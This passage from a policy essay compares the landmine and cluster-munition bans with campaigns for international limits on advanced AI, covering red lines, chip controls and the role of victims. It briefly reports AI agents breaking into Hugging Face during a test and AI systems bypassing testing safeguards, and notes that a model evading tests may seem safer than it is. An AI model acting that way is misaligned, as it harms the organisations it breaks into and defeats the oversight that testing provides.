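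The landmine ban is a precedent for only part of what advocates of AI limits ask for. They also want the limits to apply to every provider of advanced AI, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. The landmine campaign got its treaty without those two countries, so neither has to obey it.

Scholars and disarmament groups have mostly compared the two bans with efforts to limit military AI. *From Landmines to Algorithms* (Kamnerdrat, 2026) compares the landmine campaign with the one against autonomous weapons. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, concludes that many lessons of past treaties apply to new technology if campaigners adapt them. The 2026 campaigning guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic discusses AI only as a part of weapons. Although the campaigners who wrote it know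 the methods of the two bans well, they do not suggest using them against chatbots or software agents.

The best-known call to ban a kind of general-purpose AI has the same form as the landmine campaign's demand but does not mention mines. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass people at most intellectual work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developing superintelligence was safe and the public strongly supported it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, the signatories also included Mike Mullen and Susan Rice, two former American national security officials.

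### The causes compared

The table lists the main causes of the two bans' success. The entries are judgements, and several depend on which AI harm a campaign targets.

| Cause | Did it depend on visible victims? | Does it exist for general-purpose AI? | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characteristic injury | Yes for mines; cluster munitions had none | Only for sexual images | Incidents that people can picture, such as AI agents hacking a company |
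| Survivor witnesses | Yes | For chatbots and images, not for catastrophe | Scientists, company insiders, hacked organisations |
| Casualty data | Yes | Very little | Incident reports and test results |
| Short causal chain | Largely | For images and some hacking; disputed for suicides | Logs that tie an event to a model |
| Clear category to ban | No | No | A limit on computing power or on a tested ability |
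| Grafting | Slightly | Yes for misuse, hardly for loss of control | Safety rules from other industries |
| Reversed burden of proof | Partly | Often proposed, rarely law | Licences that developers must earn |
| Low military and economic value | No | No | Limits on abilities that states can do without |
| Coalition with one demand | Partly | Several coalitions, with different demands | A narrower shared demand, such as tests before release |
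| Like-minded states outside a consensus forum | Partly | Yes, but they have not asked for a ban | States with power over chips or markets |
| Monitoring by campaigners | Partly | In an early form | Independent evaluators with access to models |

### Evidence without a wound

An AI catastrophe might leave no characteristic injury. If an engineered virus killed someone, no doctor could tell from the body whether AI had helped to design the virus. Campaigners against blinding lasers worked around a similar problem by using photographs of soldiers blinded by gas. Campaigners for limits on AI could use pictures of a past pandemic in the same way, but these would show only how bad such a disaster could be, not how much AI adds to the risk.

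A commentary from RUSI, a British defence institute, relies on scientists as witnesses instead. It argues that political leaders have a duty to listen when the people building a technology warn that it threatens humanity's existence. These scientists have the kind of authority that retired generals brought to the mine ban, but the generals had seen mines used in war, while the scientists are making a forecast that some of their colleagues disagree with.

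The nearest thing to a survivor of an out-of-control AI system may be a company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into it during a test run by OpenAI. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), an account of that September's UN meetings by the head of the Future of Life Institute, records that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council together with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The council therefore heard from both the injured company and the one whose test had gone wrong. The chain of causes was shorter than for most mines, because everyone knew whose agents they were. But a hacked company attracts less sympathy than an amputee, and it has its own commercial interests.

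Governments have already cited such incidents in place of casualty figures. On 21 September 2026 the leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, with the President of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published. The signatories wrote that AI systems had recently bypassed testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission, but they mentioned no deaths or injuries.

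Governments and companies may soon have better records. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They also called for faster progress on incident reporting. The repository could do some of what Landmine Monitor does, but much of its information would come from the developers themselves. The declaration also calls for independent evaluators, who could check that information.

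A count of AI incidents would also be hard to interpret. It would rise as more people used AI, even if each model became safer, and countries that had just introduced mandatory reporting would seem to have the worst problem. Landmine campaigners could rely on rough estimates for years, but companies with large legal departments would probably challenge a similar estimate of AI incidents immediately.

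### Can anyone draw the line?

Campaigners could define the mines they wanted to ban in one sentence, as those that a person sets off. The organisers of the call for AI red lines list possible ones, such as bans on AI systems that copy themselves without permission or that nobody can switch off, but they endorse none and leave the choice to later talks between scientists and diplomats. The World Economic Forum (2025) published a similar list and acknowledged that some of its entries might lack the properties of a good red line. Sceptics see this as a sign that no bright line exists.

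Campaigners can answer that governments also committed to banning cluster munitions before defining them. But cluster munitions were easier to define, because negotiators in Dublin could count and weigh submunitions. Tests of whether an AI model can copy itself depend partly on how hard the testers try to make it do so, and a model that gets round testing safeguards may appear safer than it is.

A limit on computing power would be easier to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence. One of its thresholds is the number of arithmetical operations a developer uses to train a model. That threshold would become outdated as developers learn to get more from the same chips. MIRI would therefore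 let a technical body change it immediately when delay would be dangerous, unless the treaty's governing council objected. Countries that joined would risk the limit changing afterwards. Members of the mine treaty took no comparable risk, because its definition of a mine was not going to change.

Campaigners can avoid some of the difficulty by putting the burden of proof on developers. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, a group of scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere wrote that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, and suggested rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an unsigned write-up, attributes a similar idea to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Regulators would not have to define superintelligence,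 because a company would have to demonstrate that its system would not escape human control or teach terrorists to make biological weapons.

In the cluster munition talks, a government that failed to justify a munition lost only that munition. A rule requiring developers to prove that powerful models are safe would ban all such models if no developer could do so. Governor Newsom worried that California's stricter chatbot bill could have a similar effect. Supporters of a pause would welcome that result, but they would then be asking for a ban and should expect the opposition a ban provokes.

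Grafting, which means attaching a new rule to one that states already accept, carries over more easily. States have already outlawed biological and chemical weapons, so a rule against AI systems that help people make them would extend those bans. The red-lines call likewise builds on existing bans on sexual images of children. Both examples concern misuse, but no treaty forbids a company to lose control of a machine. Campaigners on that risk therefore have to borrow from licensing rules for aircraft or medicines, which regulate products that governments want to keep.

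### What would states have to give up?

Armies could manage without anti-personnel mines, and nobody else had a use for them. General-purpose AI is valuable to companies, hospitals, universities and armies, and some critics reject the comparison for that reason alone. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an opinion piece, calls the proposed ban futile and potentially dangerous. Even people who fear AI may hesitate to support limits that could delay medical discoveries.

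Supporters of limits reply that they aren't asking anyone to give up AI. Aguirre writes that companies can build controllable tools that cure diseases and advance science without racing to replace people. The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent for this position than the mine ban, because it let armies keep their laser range-finders. But a laser designed to blind is a separate product from a range-finder, whereas a model's ability to find software flaws helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them. It may be impossible to remove one use without weakening the other.

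In The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), an advocate of limits argues that a technology isn't inevitable just because it would make money, and cites human cloning as a counterexample. This is a reasonable answer to fatalism, but AI has paying customers and militaries that fear falling behind, while cloning had few such customers and no such militaries.

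The public is more favourable to limits than these interests suggest. In a poll released by the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. However, the institute was campaigning for the ban, and respondents did not have to weigh it against cheaper medicine or the prospect of China taking the lead in AI.

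### One demand, many allies

AI campaigners have allies as varied as the landmine campaign's but agree less about what to ask for. People at the red-lines workshops repeatedly raised six subjects, from weapons of mass destruction to children's safety. Aguirre wants licences, liability, a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, and market bans for companies that do not comply. A list this long may hinder a campaign as much as the vague goals that Krause warns about.

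Enforcing a single message can also alienate experts. Kamnerdrat, drawing on earlier research, describes how leaders of the campaign against autonomous weapons pressed robotics experts to drop arguments about arms races, which the leaders considered less emotionally resonant. This alienated some of the experts. Alienating experts would do even more harm to a campaign about catastrophic AI risk, because it relies mostly on them to testify to the danger.

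The campaign has made more progress with like-minded states. Norway, Canada and Ireland were all prominent in the earlier negotiations, and all three signed the September call. Norway and Canada also signed the Paris declaration. The Harvard clinic advises disarmament campaigners to remind Norway and Canada of their record, and AI campaigners could do the same.

These governments are still far from an Ottawa process. In September they asked companies to test models before release and asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. They set no deadline and proposed no ban. Estonia, Finland and Latvia were among the signatories, less than a year after leaving the mine treaty because Russia had not joined it. They would presumably have the same objection to an AI treaty without China.

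Like-minded states have made one binding treaty on AI through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. According to The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI*, they often excluded civil society from the negotiations. A coalition of governments can evidently agree on AI with no survivors involved and little input from campaigners. But this treaty requires members to use AI in ways compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model a company may build.

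Limits on general-purpose AI would be harder to monitor than the mine ban. Campaigners could read hospital records and visit mined land, but AI companies keep their newest models on their own computers. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, and the Future of Life Institute already publishes an AI Safety Index. But outsiders can examine a model before release only if the company cooperates or a law compels it to.

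### Why a few absent countries matter so much

When a country gives up mines and clears its fields, its farmers are safer even if Russia keeps its mines. A treaty that most countries join can therefore remove much of the harm even if the largest armies stay out. Limits on general-purpose AI don't protect the countries that adopt them from catastrophe in the same way, because a disaster that starts in one country may kill people in all of them.

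To illustrate the difference with made-up numbers, suppose ten countries have AI developers. The chance that a developer causes a global catastrophe over some period is 20 per cent in each of the two leading countries and 1 per cent in each of the other eight. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.8² × 0.99⁸), or about 41 per cent.

| Countries that stop | Remaining risk |
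|---|---|
| None | 41 per cent |
| The eight smaller developers | 36 per cent |
| The two leaders | 8 per cent |
| All ten | 0 |

A treaty joined by eight of ten countries would have about the same membership rate as the mine ban but would remove only an eighth of the risk, assuming the risk is concentrated in the leading countries. If all ten were equally dangerous, eight members would make a large difference.

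MIRI expects countries outside the treaty to react to it, while the table also assumes that they carry on as before. Researchers could move to countries without limits, and companies there could undercut competitors that pay for safety. Reckless developers would catch up as cautious ones slowed down, so a partial treaty might even increase the danger. In MIRI's view, a single careless project outside the agreement could make every member's sacrifices useless.

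This problem is specific to catastrophic risk. A country that keeps companion chatbots away from children protects its own children, just as a country that clears a minefield protects its own farmers. The bans are a much closer model for harms like these, and governments can act without waiting for the United States or China.

### Could other countries put pressure on the leaders?

MIRI's draft starts with the two leaders, the United States and China, which is the reverse of the Ottawa process. They would head the coalition and be the first members of its governing council, and other states would follow. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders themselves, but would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable enforcement measures. If sanctions and other methods failed, states could launch narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities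 developing superintelligence. Members of the mine treaty have never claimed a right to attack mine factories, and when five members withdrew, the others expressed regret.

The draft's starting point looks a long way off. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, although he and President Xi have discussed the need for guardrails. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) questioned whether global rules could be truly effective with the United States and China missing from the September call. Advocates of a treaty have several replies.

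One option is to restrict access to markets. A government can ban a foreign company from selling a model in its country even if it cannot stop the company from training it. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, and MIRI proposes that members of an international agreement ban AI services from countries outside it. Such a threat would put real pressure on companies if it came from the European Union. But a sales ban would not stop a company from using a dangerous model for its own research. Businesses in the member countries would also lose access to some of the best tools, and the United States might retaliate.

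Controls on chips would restrict AI training itself. A few companies in a few countries make the hardware for advanced AI. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that etch the smallest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading processors, and two South Korean firms and one American firm dominate the supply of fast memory. The chips also wear out, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose computing capacity. Campaigners against mines had no comparable way to restrict production, since armed groups can make a crude mine in a workshop.

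This is the strongest reply to the participation problem, but MIRI's version includes the United States and China in the coalition. American companies design most of the chips and already own many that would keep working for years. The Netherlands signed the September call, but Taiwan and South Korea did not, and both depend on American military support. China is also trying to build its own supply chain, though MIRI considers its progress slow.

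Some advocates have drafted a treaty that middle powers could start by themselves. It would take effect once its members had at least a fifth of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders, and respond together to dangerous research with escalating penalties, up to complete economic isolation. The advocates hope each superpower would eventually prefer joining the coalition to facing both it and the other superpower. However, Washington could threaten or reward members one at a time, and a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept temporary isolation.

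Verification would be difficult under any of these arrangements. Uppsala University (2026) compares autonomous weapons with biological ones because developers can work on civilian equipment and adapt a logistics model to choose targets. It argues that states accept inspection when they trust each other at a moment of shared vulnerability, and that the last such moment ended after the Cold War. Verification is somewhat less hopeless for general-purpose AI, because large data centres are easier to find than a small laboratory.

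Stigma can influence companies without inspections. In the Carnegie Council's *Banning Nuclear Weapons with 2017 Nobel Peace Prize Winner ICAN* (2017), a campaigner against nuclear weapons recalled that Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, had stopped producing them the year before, although the United States was outside the treaty. She said international stigma had made the business unprofitable. But Textron also made aircraft, so it could drop one product. A company whose whole business is AI could not drop AI, though stigma might persuade it to avoid one practice, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without supervision.

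Companies can also make promises that their governments refuse to make, though they can abandon them when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris declaration while the United States did not. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers were not on the published list, which remained open. Employees are another source of pressure. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and more than a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to keep the same limits. Global Partners Digital (2026) recommends combining this kind of movement with diplomacy led by middle powers. Landmine campaigners had little reason to organise mine factory workers, whereas AI companies depend on a small number of specialists who could leave.

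Not everyone thinks middle powers should resist. An essay from Forethought, a research group, predicts that American companies will develop superintelligence and advises middle powers to help the United States beat China in return for guarantees. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match either country individually but can keep some technological independence by working together. Both strategies use the same assets, such as chip factories and allied markets. A government that trades them for a share of American AI can hardly also threaten to withhold them.

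### Should present harms come first?

Another reason to reject the comparison is that it may divert attention from people AI has already harmed. The landmine campaign drew its authority from people who had lost limbs. A campaign about extinction could use the same methods to win politicians' and journalists' attention for people who have not been harmed, leaving less for bereaved parents and girls shown in faked sexual images. Companies may even prefer a debate about the distant future to one about their current products.

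American experience does not clearly support the fear of such a trade-off. California passed its laws on companion chatbots and on catastrophic risk in the same autumn, and some US senators are pursuing both subjects. Nobody knows what would have passed if campaigners had concentrated on one subject. The trade-off could be sharper in treaty negotiations, where diplomats have to drop some demands to save others.

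### Can today's victims speak for a future catastrophe?

Campaigners on catastrophic risk have begun to mention present victims. In the statement calling for a halt to self-improving AI systems, Aguirre writes that parents fear for their children's lives, and asks "how many people have to get hurt" before governments act. The organisers of the red-lines call list children's safety alongside loss of control.

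A victim can legitimately speak for people who have not yet been harmed. Tun Channareth, who lost his legs to a landmine, campaigned to protect others from mines. Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, has spent decades trying to prevent a future nuclear war. In both cases, however, the survivors were injured by the weapon they wanted to ban.

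The link between the victims and the proposed limit is weaker for AI. A pause on superintelligence would not have saved Adam Raine, who was using a model already on sale. His father's testimony is evidence about how a company tested a product and responded to warnings, which bears on whether the public should trust the same company with something more dangerous. It is not evidence that a future system will escape human control, and a campaign that let an audience think so would be using a family's grief to support a claim the family cannot vouch for.

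This could also hurt the families. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, and a campaign that treated the case as a first sign of extinction would give the company's lawyers a claim that is easy to attack. If a jury found for the company, opponents could present the verdict as a defeat for both causes.

But it would be condescending to keep parents out of the campaign for their own protection. Megan Garcia, who has already campaigned in California, can surely decide for herself whether to support a treaty on advanced AI. The Harvard clinic's guide says that affected communities should describe the harm and also help decide how to address it. By that standard, a campaign should tell parents exactly which demand they would be endorsing and give them a say in what it concedes. It should also be willing to hold out for rules that would protect children like theirs, even when dropping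 those rules would make an agreement on catastrophic risk easier to reach.

Both causes make some of the same demands. Jane Doe asked the Senate for testing and outside certification, which is close to what the leaders who signed the September call want for the most advanced models. She could argue for these measures from what happened to her son, without claiming to know anything about superintelligence.
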